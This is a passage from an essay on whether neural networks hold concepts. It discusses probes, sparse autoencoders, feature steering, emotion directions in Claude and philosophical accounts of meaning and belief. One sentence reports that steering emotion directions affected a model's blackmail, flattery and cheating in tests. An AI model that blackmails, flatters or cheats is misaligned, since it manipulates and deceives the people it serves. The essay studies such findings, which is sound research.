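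Nobody rewarded the birds for matching relations, whereas the fine-tuned networks had labelled examples of exactly what they had to do. This could be a reason to treat the birds differently from those networks, but not from the models Minegishi and colleagues tested, which received only two examples of each pattern and no feedback. Those models had learned from a lot of human text, which contains many descriptions of patterns and analogies. This might explain how they acquired the ability, but Nelson's argument concerns what a subject needs in order to pass, not how the subject acquired it.

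Nelson could also say that his argument applies only to creatures that navigate by inner maps. Such an animal needs the distances between marks to find its way, whereas an image network can use some of its hundreds of numbers per patch to record how alike two objects are. But a crow's brain has many millions of neurons, and it is hard to see why some of them couldn't record likeness too.

Passing therefore doesn't seem to be enough by itself, though this doesn't mean that the birds lack the concept. *How do crows and parrots come to spontaneously perceive relations-between-relations?* (2021) suggests that they acquire an abstract rule of sameness by matching many different kinds of single items, and this may be right. Trials like the one with the unequal spoons would help to test it. If crows matched two slightly different spoons with a key and a leaf, they would be treating difference as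 people do. The evidence for a general representation of sameness is currently stronger for the fine-tuned image networks than for the crows, because researchers have changed that representation in the networks and seen their answers change. The crows' success after so little relevant training does count in their favor.

### Does the ability belong to the pretrained network?

Fine-tuning may have taught CLIP and DINOv2 to compare objects, which they couldn't do before. On the simpler task, Lepori and colleagues fine-tuned the networks on 6,400 pictures, showing each picture 200 times, for a total of 1.28 million presentations. A sceptic could say that the result therefore tells us little about what the networks learned in pretraining.

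Pretraining clearly contributed something. When Lepori and colleagues trained a network of the same type from random weights, it scored 76.5% on judging whether two objects matched and 50.1%, no better than guessing, on comparing two pairs. In these tests, each shape had appeared in only two colours during training. But pretraining may have contributed good representations of shape and colour rather than the concept SAME. Similarly, a child who can already tell letters apart will learn to spot double letters faster than one who can't, even if neither has thought about double letters before.

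Lepori and colleagues tried to supply what was missing by changing the training from random weights. The new training encouraged the network to represent shape and colour separately and to compare objects in stages. When only one of these was encouraged, the network scored 54% or lower at comparing pairs on new pictures. Encouraging both raised the score to 94%, though it was only 77% on new combinations of shape and colour. So separate representations of shape and colour were not enough, and a pretrained network probably also brings something that makes comparison in stages easier to learn. This does not show that the pretrained network represented sameness before fine-tuning.

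Kroupin and Carey's work with children suggests a way to find out. Four-year-olds usually fail relational match-to-sample, which might mean that they can't represent sameness or just that they don't think to use it. Kroupin and Carey gave them eight trials of matching single cards by size or by number, and corrected them when they were wrong. The children then scored above chance on relational match-to-sample without any feedback. The practice trials never involved a relation between items, so they can't have taught the children what sameness is. The children must have already had the concept and become more willing to rely on it, perhaps because the practice discouraged them from matching by colour and shape.

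The models that changed their preference when asked to think step by step may be in a similar position to these children. GPT-5.4-mini usually chose the familiar objects, but it could find the pattern when prompted to reason. Researchers could adapt the children's experiment for CLIP and DINOv2 by briefly fine-tuning the networks to match single objects by size, then testing whether their embeddings group identical pairs together. If they did, and the same fine-tuning did not help a network with random weights, researchers could reasonably credit the pretrained network with a representation of sameness. If they did not, the ability to compare pairs would seem to come largely from the 1.28 million presentations.

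## What reading and changing a network's activations can show

Fine-tuning can give a network an ability it didn't have before. Training an activation probe doesn't change the network's weights, so it can't do this. But probing still raises a similar doubt, because the category comes from the labels and the network may not sort by it.

### How a probe learns

Most probes are linear, which means that they rely on a weighted sum. If h is the network's activation for an input, the probe computes

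p = σ(w · h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here w contains one weight for each number in h, b is a constant, and σ converts the sum into a number between 0 and 1. The probe classifies the input as a member of the category if p is above 0.5. Geometrically, w is a direction in activation space, and the probe places a flat boundary at right angles to it.

To train the probe, a researcher runs labelled examples through the network and records the activations. For each example, a program compares p with the label y, which is 1 for members and 0 for everything else. It adds η(y − p)h to the weights and η(y − p) to b, where η sets the speed of learning. Suppose h is (2, 1), the weights are (1, −1) and b is 0. The weighted sum is 1, so p is 0.73. If the example is a member, the error, y − p, is 0.27. With η set to 1, the weights become (1.54, −0.73), b becomes 0.27, and p for the same example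 rises to 0.93. The program repeats this many times, and the researcher then tests the probe on new examples. Soto and Wasserman's model of pigeons learns in much the same way, by adjusting its links in proportion to the error.

### Scrambled labels

A large enough probe can learn almost any labelling, so high accuracy may reflect the probe's capacity to memorise. Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a way to measure this capacity in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. Their probes identified the part of speech of each word in English sentences, using activations from an early language model called ELMo. For the control task, they gave each word a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word appeared, so "dog" might always be tagged as a past-tense verb. Grammar doesn't help predict these tags, so the probe has to recognise each word and memorise its tag.

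Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task. For the linear probe, it was 97.2 − 71.2, or 26 points.

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes were equally accurate on the real task, but the largest could have achieved most of its accuracy by memorising words. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second, but its selectivity was about five points higher on the second. One explanation is that individual words are easier to identify from the first layer.

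So selectivity does not measure the probe alone. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) makes the same objection, after finding that accuracy on a control task dropped substantially when the activations came from a random model. A more serious limit is that selectivity can't detect proxies. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of networks, treats high selectivity as a sign that the activations genuinely encode the property. But a probe for cows that relied on grass would also have high selectivity, because it would do well with the real labels and badly with random ones.

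### Probes for ambition and envy

In *What are They Thinking?*, Abdelwahab, Collins and colleagues at the University of Toronto (2026) took more care than usual to guard against proxies for the concepts they studied. They trained linear probes for ambition, investigation, democracy and envy on seven language models. They took passages of one to three sentences from old books and had GPT-4o write two new passages with the structure of each, one expressing the concept and one not. One pair for ambition was "'I aim to reach a million followers this year,' announced Jake confidently" and "'I need the followers to see this,' posted Sarah with certainty." Because the two passages have similar structures, sentence structure should not help the probe tell them apart.

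The researchers also removed pairs containing obvious words such as "ambition" and "aspire". GPT-4o then relabelled every passage, and they kept only the pairs whose labels differed, which left between 8,296 and 15,350 passages for each concept. In a hand-labelled sample, GPT-4o agreed with the human labels on 92% to 98% of passages, depending on the concept.

Probes on a middle layer and the final layer of Llama-3-8B classified about 90% to 96% of new passages correctly. These probes had 4,096 weights each, so the researchers also compressed the activations to make the probes smaller. For ambition, a probe with 80 weights scored 80% in the middle layer and 88% in the final one, and a probe with 40 weights scored 78% and 84%. A probe with so few weights can't memorise thousands of passages, so this is good evidence that the activations contain the information.

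In another, less informative control, the researchers trained probes on random labels and tested them on the true ones, and accuracy fell to about 50%. Any probe would score about that, however good it was at memorising, because random labels provide no information about the true ones. A control closer to Hewitt and Liang's would use a random rule that also applied to the test passages, such as a random label for each possible final word.

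When Abdelwahab and colleagues averaged the embeddings of the individual words, before the first layer had combined them, a probe for ambition still scored 87%, so the choice of words alone must carry much of the information. To test whether the model does more than register words, the researchers wrote 32-sentence stories in which only two sentences expressed the concept. A probe on the activation at the latest word rose above 0.5, on average, during those two sentences and fell below it elsewhere. A probe on the average of all activations so far did not follow the concept. The researchers conclude that the model goes beyond a simple bag of words. But averaging over a whole story would also dilute the vocabulary of any one sentence, so an average over the last twenty words or so would be a fairer comparison.

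### Whose category is it?

Abdelwahab and colleagues defined ambition as a character's desire to achieve a goal, higher status or a result through effort, skill or courage. They reached their definitions by labelling examples and revising the wording over two or three rounds. GPT-4o then used the definition to assign labels, and the probe found the direction in Llama's activations that best reproduced them, so neither the definition nor the labels came from Llama.

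Llama might instead have a wider category, such as wanting something badly. The probe could still score well, because the researchers had told GPT-4o to make the negative passages completely irrelevant to ambition. This meant the probe was hardly trained to distinguish ambition from similar states, such as greed, hope and determination. One of the positive passages for envy, in which the speaker wants to wear another man's Olympic gold medal while the crowd cheers, could easily pass for ambition.

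The philosopher Timo Freiesleben describes the same problem in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023). If basketballs are the only orange things in a collection of pictures, researchers looking for a direction that represents basketballs may find one that represents the color orange.

Still, the labels alone could not have produced these scores. Llama's activations must be arranged so that a flat boundary separates most passages about ambition from the rest, including new ones. We can reasonably conclude that something close to ambition is easy to read from them. To test whether Llama itself uses this category, researchers could try borderline cases, such as a clerk who longs for promotion but does nothing to get it. If Llama and GPT-4o sorted these cases differently, and the probe's output matched Llama's choices, that would be much stronger evidence that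 the probe had found a category Llama uses.

### Information that nothing uses

Untrained networks provide the clearest evidence that a category can be readable from activations without being used. In *SAEBench* (2025), probes averaged 94% on a trained language model and 84% on the same model before training, when its weights were still random. An untrained model's predictions are essentially random, so it can't be using the information to predict anything. Probes can still recover the categories because the activations retain enough information about the text.

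To find out whether a network uses some information, researchers need to intervene by changing an activation and checking whether the output changes as predicted. Lepori and colleagues added a direction for "different" to a network's activations, which changed its judgments about pairs. Freiesleben includes this requirement in his account of representation, on which part of a model represents a concept if it is active when the concept applies, and if removing or manipulating it changes the role that the concept plays in the model's predictions.

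Freiesleben uses these conditions to criticise the search for concepts in single units, which are the individual numbers or filters within a network's layers. One well-known method compares the region of a picture that activates a unit with the region where people see an object. The score is the area where the two regions overlap divided by the total area they cover. If each region covers 100 pixels and they share eight, the total area is 192 pixels and the score is 8/192, or about 4%. That is just enough for the method to count the unit as a detector for the object. Even the best examples Freiesleben found scored only 30%. In one network, up to 37 units counted as detectors for aeroplanes.

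The units also did badly on the second condition. Removing units reduced accuracy on the relevant class by only about 8% on average, though by 50% in one case. Other researchers found that discouraging units from specialising in particular classes during training could improve a network's performance. These results weaken some of the evidence for Räz's argument that networks learn how concepts are connected, because that evidence included a single unit for aeroplanes.

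Freiesleben expects that removing all 37 aeroplane units would make little difference. This is less certain, because the units might back one another up, in which case removing them all would have a much larger effect than removing a few. The subtitle of *Refit the Probe* (2026) states that removing a single direction "is not a necessity test". A network may also hold the same information along several directions, and a new probe trained after the removal could show whether it does. So if a network still recognises aeroplanes after researchers remove one unit or direction, we can't conclude that it had no representation of them. Freiesleben's argument is strongest against the idea that each concept has its own unit. He accepts that networks may learn human concepts and store them in a more distributed way.

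### Splitting activations without labels

Sparse autoencoders look for distributed representations of this kind, and they do it without labels. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rebuild another network's activations from a large stock of directions, using only a few at a time:

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Here x is the activation, b is a constant list of numbers, each d is a direction, and each f is the strength of that direction, which is usually zero. Training makes the following quantity as small as possible, where x̂ is the rebuilt activation:

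|x − x̂|² + λ Σ fᵢ|dᵢ|

The first term penalises inaccurate reconstruction, the second penalises using many directions at once, and λ sets the balance between the two terms. Each direction, together with its strength, is one feature.

Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained three sparse autoencoders on a middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. The largest had about 34 million features, about 65% of which were never active in a sample of ten million tokens. On average, fewer than 300 were active at once. The researchers interpreted a feature by examining the texts that activated it most strongly, so they named the categories but did not choose them in advance.

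One feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge. When the researchers gave the model the opening sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in several languages, including Chinese, Russian and Greek, this feature had the highest average activity in every language. It also responded to pictures of the bridge, although the autoencoder was trained only on activations from text. These responses show that the feature detects more than the bridge's English name.

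They also tested the feature's specificity, which is how reliably the text relates to the bridge when the feature is active. Another model, Claude 3 Opus, rated about 1,000 examples from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (the description fits cleanly). The strongest activations were nearly all for references to the bridge, but weaker ones included references to other bridges and tourist attractions. A forum post, *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, objects that the name is therefore misleading. It estimates from the published graph that fewer than 10% of the feature's activations are strong enough to fit the name, and that the text behind a typical activation has nothing to do with the bridge.

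This objection to the name is fair, but it is a weaker objection to the feature. Templeton and colleagues point out that strong activations affect the model's behaviour most. Weak ones might also indicate low confidence, or a resemblance to the bridge. The objection matters more if a developer wants to use a feature as an alarm, because most alarms would be false if every weak activation set one off.

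### The bridge and the misspelled variable

When the researchers amplified the bridge feature, the model kept mentioning the bridge and, when asked about its physical form, replied, "I am the Golden Gate Bridge." Beckmann and Queloz report that without the change, it said it was an artificial intelligence with no physical form. The doubt about ordinary use still remains, because a signal so far above the normal range might affect parts of the network that it doesn't usually affect.

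Another feature provides better evidence of ordinary use. It responded to the variable "right" misspelled as "rihgt" in three programming languages, but not to the same misspelling in English prose. It also responded to other mistakes in code, such as dividing by zero. Amplifying it made the model predict an error message for code that worked. Suppressing it when the code contained a real mistake made the model predict the output that the correct code would have produced. Suppression is especially informative because the feature was already active and the change removed a normal response to errors.

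Templeton and colleagues also found a feature for addition. It was active for a function called "bar" if the function added two numbers, but not if it multiplied them. It was also active when "bar" only called another function that did the adding, so it can't have depended on the name or on a nearby plus sign. When the model had to work out the result of code involving addition, this feature was among the ten that contributed most to the answer. Amplifying it made the model treat 1 × 2 as 1 + 2 and answer 3. This is some evidence that the model uses the feature when it answers correctly, which the bridge experiment did not establish.

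### Could random features do as well?

A feature that people can easily name may still be a product of the autoencoder. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested this with artificial activations they built from 3,200 known directions. When some directions were much more common than others, as in real networks, three of the four types of autoencoder they tried recovered only 7% to 9% of the directions, and the fourth recovered 43%. All four still accounted for about 71% of the variation in the activations, so an autoencoder can rebuild activations fairly well without recovering most of the directions that produced them.

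They then trained autoencoders on real language models but kept some components at or near their random starting values. These autoencoders did almost as well as fully trained ones on standard tests. They scored 0.87 against 0.90 for how well a description of a feature predicts when it is active, and 0.73 against 0.72 for making precise changes to the model's behaviour. One possible reason is the number of features. For one model, the autoencoder had 73,728 directions in a space of 2,304 dimensions, so even random directions might often lie near something useful.

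Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, randomised the language model instead of the autoencoder. In many cases, features from the random models were about as easy to describe as those from trained ones, particularly for larger models. But the random models' features were usually tied to one or a few tokens, like a feature that responds only to the word "bridge". In the trained models, features became less tied to particular tokens in later layers. A random network can pass on differences between the words in its input, which the autoencoder then finds.

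These results make it unwise to treat a list of nameable features as a list of the model's concepts. They cast less doubt on the bridge feature, because it responds to both Greek text and photographs, a kind of generalisation that a random network has no way to learn. The evidence for the code and addition features is similarly specific. There is still some doubt about whether the autoencoder divides things up as the model does. The forum post reports that a search of the largest autoencoder's published feature list found counterparts for only seven of 22 safety-related features from the smallest. A commenter on the post pointed out that the list might be incomplete. But if a feature appears only under certain autoencoder settings, we should hesitate to call it one of the model's own categories.

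### Emotion concepts in Claude

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, used a method between probes and sparse autoencoders. They chose 171 emotion words, such as "calm" and "desperate", and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 12 stories on each of 100 topics for every word. They averaged the model's activations over each emotion's stories and subtracted the average across all the emotions to get a direction for each. They then removed from these directions the components along which activations varied most in emotionally neutral text.

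People chose the words, but Claude, the model under study, produced the examples, so the directions reflect how Claude portrays desperation. The researchers also did not choose how the directions are arranged. The main difference between the directions correlated at 0.81 with human ratings of how pleasant the emotions are. The researchers do not find this surprising, since embeddings of the emotion words alone might show something similar.

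The directions responded to situations as well as to words. In one test, a user says that a painkiller has worked wonderfully and asks for help getting more. When the dose in the message rose from 1,000 to 8,000 milligrams, activity along the "terrified" direction increased in the later layers. Only the dose changed, and the user sounds delighted in both versions, so a detector for frightened language would have missed the difference.

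To test whether the directions affect behaviour, Sofroniew and colleagues had the model choose between pairs of activities from a set of 64 and converted its choices into Elo scores, the ratings used in chess. They then added an emotion direction while the model processed half of the activities. Adding "blissful" raised the scores of those activities by 212 points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, a gain of 212 points means that an activity previously chosen half the time would be chosen about 77% of the time. Across 35 emotions, the directions most strongly associated with the model's existing preferences also tended to change them most, with a correlation of 0.85. They also report effects on blackmail, flattery and cheating in tests.

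The additions were large, at half the typical length of an activation, but the size of the effects matched the model's ordinary preferences, which makes it less likely that the researchers had merely disrupted the model. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) interprets these results as evidence of emotion concepts, not of complete artificial emotions. That seems right, since a reader needs the concept of fear to follow a ghost story but doesn't have to be afraid. Sofroniew and colleagues also say that their results do not imply that the model feels anything.

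In the same study, the researchers trained another probe to detect a speaker's lasting emotional state, even when the conversation was about something else. On dialogues it wasn't trained on, the probe identified the right emotion out of 15 between 39% and 83% of the time, depending on the kind of dialogue, compared with under 7% for guessing. But when they ran it on a large collection of ordinary documents, the passages that activated it most had little discernible emotional content. The researchers suspect that the probe had learned quirks of the artificial dialogues. Abdelwahab and colleagues acknowledge that the Toronto probes might have a similar weakness, because GPT-4o wrote both the training and test passages.

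### What each kind of evidence rules out

| Evidence | What it rules out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A probe is accurate on new examples | The activations contain no information about the category | Memorising, proxies, and whether the network uses the information |
| The probe does badly on random labels | The probe succeeded mainly by memorising items | Proxies and use |
| The probe does much better than on an untrained network | All the readable information was simply passed on from the input | Proxies and use |
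| An autoencoder finds the feature without labels | The researchers' labels created the grouping | Whether the autoencoder created it, and whether its name is right |
| Amplifying a feature changes the output as predicted | The feature can't affect the output | Whether the feature does the same work in ordinary use |
| Suppressing a feature removes an ability | The network did not rely on the feature in those cases | Exactly which category the feature stands for |

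A single feature for dogs and foxes could produce every result in the table if the experimenters tested it only with dogs, cats and cars. Amplifying it might make a language model write about dogs, because people write about dogs much more often than about foxes. Researchers who want to credit a model with the concept DOG therefore need to include foxes, wolves and jackals in their tests, and to check whether suppressing the supposed dog feature also affects how the model handles those animals.

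## What a language requirement implies for different kinds of network

If concepts require language, as Davidson and Brandom hold, an image-only network has none, however well it distinguishes dogs from foxes, wolves and jackals. Suppose a state in DINOv3 responded to every breed of dog and to nothing else, and suppressing it stopped the network from grouping dogs together. Davidson would still deny that the network had the concept of a dog, because it would have no idea that it could be wrong about one, and Brandom would deny it because the network would draw no inferences from its response.

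Adding speech output to the network would not change this. An engineer could connect DINOv3 to a probe and a loudspeaker that announces "dog" when an image shows one, but this would only be a more accurate version of Brandom's parrot. If she added rules, such as that dogs are animals and that nothing is both a dog and a cat, the device would also announce "animal" and withdraw any earlier announcement of "cat". This device is harder to dismiss as a parrot, because something now follows from its response. But DINOv3 computes the same embeddings with or without the rules, so any credit belongs to the whole device and not to DINOv3.

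This verdict is of little use for comparing image networks, since one that groups dogs by their anatomy and one that groups them by the grass around them both fail the language requirement. But Brandom is willing to let others call labels a kind of concept. On that usage, we can still learn what a network's labels apply to from sorting tests and interventions, and the language requirement concerns a further ability that no image-only network has.

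### Do captions count as language?

CLIP is a harder case because people wrote the captions it trained on. It has an image network and a text network, and training moves each picture's embedding towards the embedding of its own caption and away from those of other captions.

Davidson's idea of triangulation gives one reason to think the captions matter. A photograph of a dog and the caption "a dog on a beach" have a common cause, the dog. Over millions of such pairs, the captions may help settle that the network is responding to dogs and not just patterns of pixels, much as our response to the bell settles what Davidson's salivating dog is responding to. But Davidson found this kind of triangulation in fish and monkeys too, and CLIP can't disagree with the people who wrote its captions. If a caption writer mistakes a fox for a dog, training adjusts the weights to fit the mistake.

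For Brandom, matching the word "dog" to pictures of dogs is labelling, even if CLIP does it perfectly. CLIP also places related phrases close together, which might look like the beginnings of inference. But cosine similarity is the same in both directions:

s(poodle, dog) = s(dog, poodle)

Inference often runs only one way. Being a poodle implies being a dog, but not the reverse. Phrases can also have close embeddings for reasons unrelated to implication. "Dog" and "lead" might be close because dogs and leads often appear in the same pictures. The embeddings may contain information about what implies what, but closeness alone does not express it.

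So on either view, a network does not have a language just because it was trained on captions. Training on captions might still change which categories the network forms, and researchers can test whether it does.

### What captions do to visual categories

Russian has separate words for two shades of blue. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) reviews evidence that Russian speakers tell these shades apart faster, and that the advantage disappears when they do a verbal task at the same time. The words therefore seem to help while people are looking. In CLIP's image network, by contrast, any effect of the training captions is already in the weights, so it remains when the input contains no text.

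*Representations in vision and language converge in a shared, multidimensional space* (2025) compared image networks trained on a language model's embeddings with image networks trained on category labels. The networks trained on embeddings matched people's similarity judgements more closely. They also matched judgements about pictures more closely than the embeddings themselves did, so they seem to have kept visual information that the language model lacked. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of words, because an embedding contains far more detail than a single label.

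In *Vision Models Capture Complementary Representations in Children That Converge in Adults*, Bersch, Schaumlöffel and colleagues (2026) came closer to a fair comparison. They analysed EEG recordings from 16 eight-year-olds, 11 twelve-year-olds and 20 adults looking at 48 pictures of faces, toys, scenes and body parts. For every pair of pictures, they calculated how much the brain responses differed and how much a network's activations differed, then checked whether the two measures ranked the pairs similarly. CLIP already agreed with the responses of eight-year-olds, while networks trained without captions agreed more strongly with those of older participants.

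Those networks also differed from CLIP in their training data, so Bersch and colleagues compared two networks with the same design, training pictures and amount of training. One had learned to match pictures with captions, and the other to match altered versions of the same picture. In children, one intermediate layer of the network trained on captions again captured something about the brain responses that the other network did not. The researchers call this analysis exploratory and say they can't isolate the effect of language because the training tasks differed in other ways. Much of CLIP's agreement with the brain responses also disappeared when they removed differences between the four categories and between living and non-living things.

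This suggests that captions mainly group pictures, much as labels would. Mehta and Bonner trained a network on just eight broad labels, and its similarities were closer to people's than CLIP's were. Captions don't seem to be necessary for good visual representations either, since Xie and Alanwar cite evidence that networks trained without any language now match those trained with it. For now, it seems reasonable to treat captions as a rich source of labels, which can affect how a network sorts without making it a speaker of a language.

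Some newer models accept pictures and reply in text, so they can at least take part in a conversation about what a picture shows. But Xie and Alanwar cite studies in which such models often answered questions without using the image, and when they gave six models conflicting pictures and text, many answers copied the text. They found the opposite problem in a model that controls a robot. It followed its instructions on 97% of trials when nothing else in the scene identified the task, but on none when the layout of the scene did. Triangulation requires both parties to respond to the same thing, and a model that writes that a cube is red only because the question mentioned a red cube isn't responding to the cube.

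### What fluent text leaves out

A language model can give reasons, draw consequences and admit a mistake when a user points it out. On the surface, it does everything that Davidson and Brandom ask. But Millière and Buckner recall that in 1981 the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that converses intelligently by looking up each remark in a gigantic database of possible exchanges. Few people would credit this machine with concepts, however good its conversation. Millière and Buckner explain that language models don't work like this, because they can memorise only a limited amount and they produce text that never appeared in their training data. Block's machine still shows that anyone who requires language for concepts must require more than suitable replies.

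Davidson would also require interpretation. On his view, we work out what people mean by assuming that most of their beliefs are true and fit together, and a speaker must be able to do the same with us. This includes noticing when someone uses a familiar word in an unfamiliar way. Wu and Xiao (2026) tested something close to this ability in *When Local Definitions Are Missing*. In one example, a contract defines "Trademarks" as the names in an attached list, and another clause requires a distributor to report unauthorised use of the Trademarks. Without the definition, GPT-5.6-terra gave the wrong answer about whether the distributor had to report a similar name that wasn't on the list. It answered correctly once it had the definition.

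The best models follow unusual definitions very well when they are given them. On 1,244 questions that gave a word a new meaning, GPT-6-astra followed the new meaning 99.8% of the time, GPT-5.6-terra 95.0%, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 63.0%. Models had more trouble when the definitions were missing. On questions about invented vocabularies, GPT-6-astra was wrong 36.5% of the time when a common word had a special meaning, compared with 4.2% when words had their usual meanings. DeepSeek V4 Flash answered each question ten more times, and for 41% of its original mistakes it gave the same wrong answer every time. Its stated confidence was little help in identifying wrong answers, and having it first write its own explanation of the word hardly improved its answers.

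A person who saw only the clause about reporting could easily make the same mistake. But a careful reader might notice the capital letter in "Trademarks" and ask what the word means in the contract. Wu and Xiao's questions were multiple choice, so the models could not ask. A better test of interpretation would let them ask.

### Can anyone hold a model to what it says?

For Brandom, someone who calls an animal a rabbit takes on a commitment, and others can object if the speaker then denies that rabbits are animals.

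Arai and Tsugawa (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?*, think Brandom's theory suits language models well. It explains meaning by the inferences that a community treats as correct rather than by links between words and things, so it matters less that a model has had no contact with things such as rabbits. It also treats public norms as more basic than private mental states, so Arai and Tsugawa can stay neutral about whether models have intentions. They think the norms can come from fine-tuning with human feedback.

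In this kind of training, a second network learns people's preferences between answers. For each pair of answers, its training tries to reduce

L = −ln σ(r₁ − r₂)

where r₁ is the score of the preferred answer, r₂ is the score of the other answer, and σ is the same function as in the formula for a probe. Suppose the question is whether a rabbit is an animal, and people prefer "yes". If the second network scores "yes" at 2 and "no" at 0, L is 0.13. If it has the scores the other way round, L is 2.13, and training changes the network much more. The language model then trains on these scores, with a penalty for straying too far from how it wrote before.

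Training a model on people's rankings of its answers gives it a standard that comes from other people, and probably rewards many of the inferences Brandom has in mind. But people may rank an answer lower because it contradicts itself or because it is rude, and the ranking doesn't record which. Brandom's account depends on the difference between saying something unwelcome and saying something one has no right to assert.

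Learning from other people's reactions is also different from being answerable to them. Within a conversation, a user can quote a model's earlier claim and ask it to defend or withdraw it. In a new conversation, the same model may generate the opposite claim, and without a record of the first conversation it can't recognise the earlier claim as its own. If an airline's chatbot promises a refund, a court might hold the airline to the promise, but the commitment would then be the airline's. A model that kept records and corrected its earlier claims would come closer to what Brandom requires.

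Arai and Tsugawa acknowledge tensions between Brandom's theory and the way networks compute, and they think their claims need more empirical support. They also seem too quick to reject the theory that a sentence's meaning is the conditions under which it would be true. They object that it would imply that language models produce meaningless text, which they find counterintuitive, but some philosophers accept that implication.

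### Which bat is in the window?

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that words have a meaning on a particular occasion only if the speaker has certain intentions, and that language models lack those intentions. In one of their examples, Sita sees something in a window, takes it for a flying mammal and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is the kind of bat used in sport, and they take her to mean that kind. Hattiangadi and Schoubye think most people would call her statement false, though it is true as her listeners understand it. If so, her intention helps to determine what she said.

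They extend this argument from ambiguous words to all words. The same sounds could belong to many possible languages, so something has to settle which one a speaker is using. If Sita says there is something in the boot, her intention settles whether she is speaking British English and means part of a car. A speaker can also rely on someone else's intention. If Sita overhears the remark about the bat and repeats it without knowing which kind of bat the original speaker meant, her report means whatever that speaker intended.

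The people who wrote a model's training text used "bat" in both senses. Even if the model's words likewise get their meaning from those people, something still has to determine which sense the model is following.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye deny that anything in a model could settle which meaning of an ambiguous word applies, partly because models train only on text, though many no longer do. They also appeal to the way models process information, which researchers can investigate. Suppose a model writes that a bat is stuck in the window and advises the reader to wear gloves. If its features for animals were active when it wrote "bat", and suppressing them made it continue with a remark about cricket, something in the model would be settling which kind of bat the sentence was about. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could still deny that this was an intention, but they could no longer base that denial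 on the word's ambiguity.

Their argument also creates a problem for the view that concepts need language. Sita's sentence is about an animal because she already has a belief that involves the concept of that animal. If speakers need concepts to mean anything, they can't get those concepts from speaking fluently. A model whose sentences are meaningless might still have a concept of bats and lack only the intentions. Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that people can learn from what chatbots write, as they can learn the time from a clock that doesn't mean anything by it.

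### Do models have beliefs?

In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) make a more favourable case, based on what happens inside language models. They take five conditions from different theories of representation and argue that language models meet them all. A system's internal states must carry information about the world, affect its behaviour, take part in familiar patterns of reasoning, have a structure that mirrors what they represent, and result from some process of selection. One of their main examples is the model trained on Othello moves. Probes classified each of the 64 squares as black, white or empty from the model's activations, with an error rate of 1.7%.

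Because the five conditions come from rival theories, a sceptic can't easily avoid the conclusion by choosing a different theory. But having beliefs about a board takes more than representing it, because beliefs also help to explain what someone does, given what they want. Goldstein and Levinstein think models' behaviour in games suggests something like plans, but they consider the evidence inconclusive. Their main question is whether a model's output is stable enough for goals to be the best explanation of it. Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever argue more directly that models have beliefs and desires because they can answer questions and make suggestions.

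Stability matters to Davidson's interpreter as well. If someone defines a sonnet correctly but regularly calls limericks sonnets, it is hard to say what that person means by "sonnet". So it is important to know whether models use words the way they define them.

### Good definitions, unreliable use

Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, tested this with seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. They chose 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, such as the haiku, the zero-sum game and the sunk cost fallacy. The models gave correct definitions 94.2% of the time. The researchers then checked how well each model could use the concepts it had defined correctly, in three kinds of task:

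- **Classification.** The model decides whether an example fits the concept.
- **Generation.** It produces an example that also meets some extra conditions.
- **Editing.** It changes an example so that it fits the concept, or so that it no longer does.

Mancoridis and colleagues report failure rates of 0.55 for classification and 0.40 for both generation and editing, but the first figure is on a different scale. Someone who guesses the answers to yes-or-no questions will get half of them wrong. The researchers therefore doubled the error rate for classification, so that a score of 1 would mean guessing:

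0.55 ≈ 2 × 0.27

The models gave wrong answers to about 27% of the classification questions. The other two rates were not doubled, so about 40% of those answers really were wrong.

In one example, GPT-4o correctly explained that an ABAB rhyme scheme rhymes the first line with the third and the second with the fourth. When asked to complete an ABAB poem, it wrote "soft" where the scheme required a rhyme for "out". When asked whether the two words rhyme, it answered that they don't.

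Mancoridis and colleagues call this Potemkin understanding, after the fake villages that Grigory Potemkin supposedly built to impress Catherine the Great. They argue that exams work for people because people misunderstand concepts in a limited number of ways. Someone who thinks that a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will both define it wrongly and write it wrongly. In their notation, an interpretation f classifies every possible definition or example of a concept as valid or invalid, and f* is the correct interpretation. An exam consisting of questions S is a good test of people if, for every interpretation f that a person might have,

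f(x) = f*(x) for all x in S implies f = f*

A model might have an interpretation that no person would have, which agrees with f* on the exam but differs from it elsewhere. Its exam results would then be misleading.

The researchers also had models produce examples and non-examples of a concept and judge them in a separate query. On average, about 11% of a model's judgements contradicted what it had set out to produce. The rate was 32% for GPT-4o but under 2% for o3-mini, which reasons before it answers.

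### How unusual are these failures?

The claim about people is the weakest part of the argument. A forum post, *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, points out that students often memorise definitions they can't apply. It also criticises the study for having no human baseline, though it speculates that people would do better than the models did. Its objection that doubling the error rate makes the results look worse is fair for classification, but the post wrongly halves the rates for generation and editing too.

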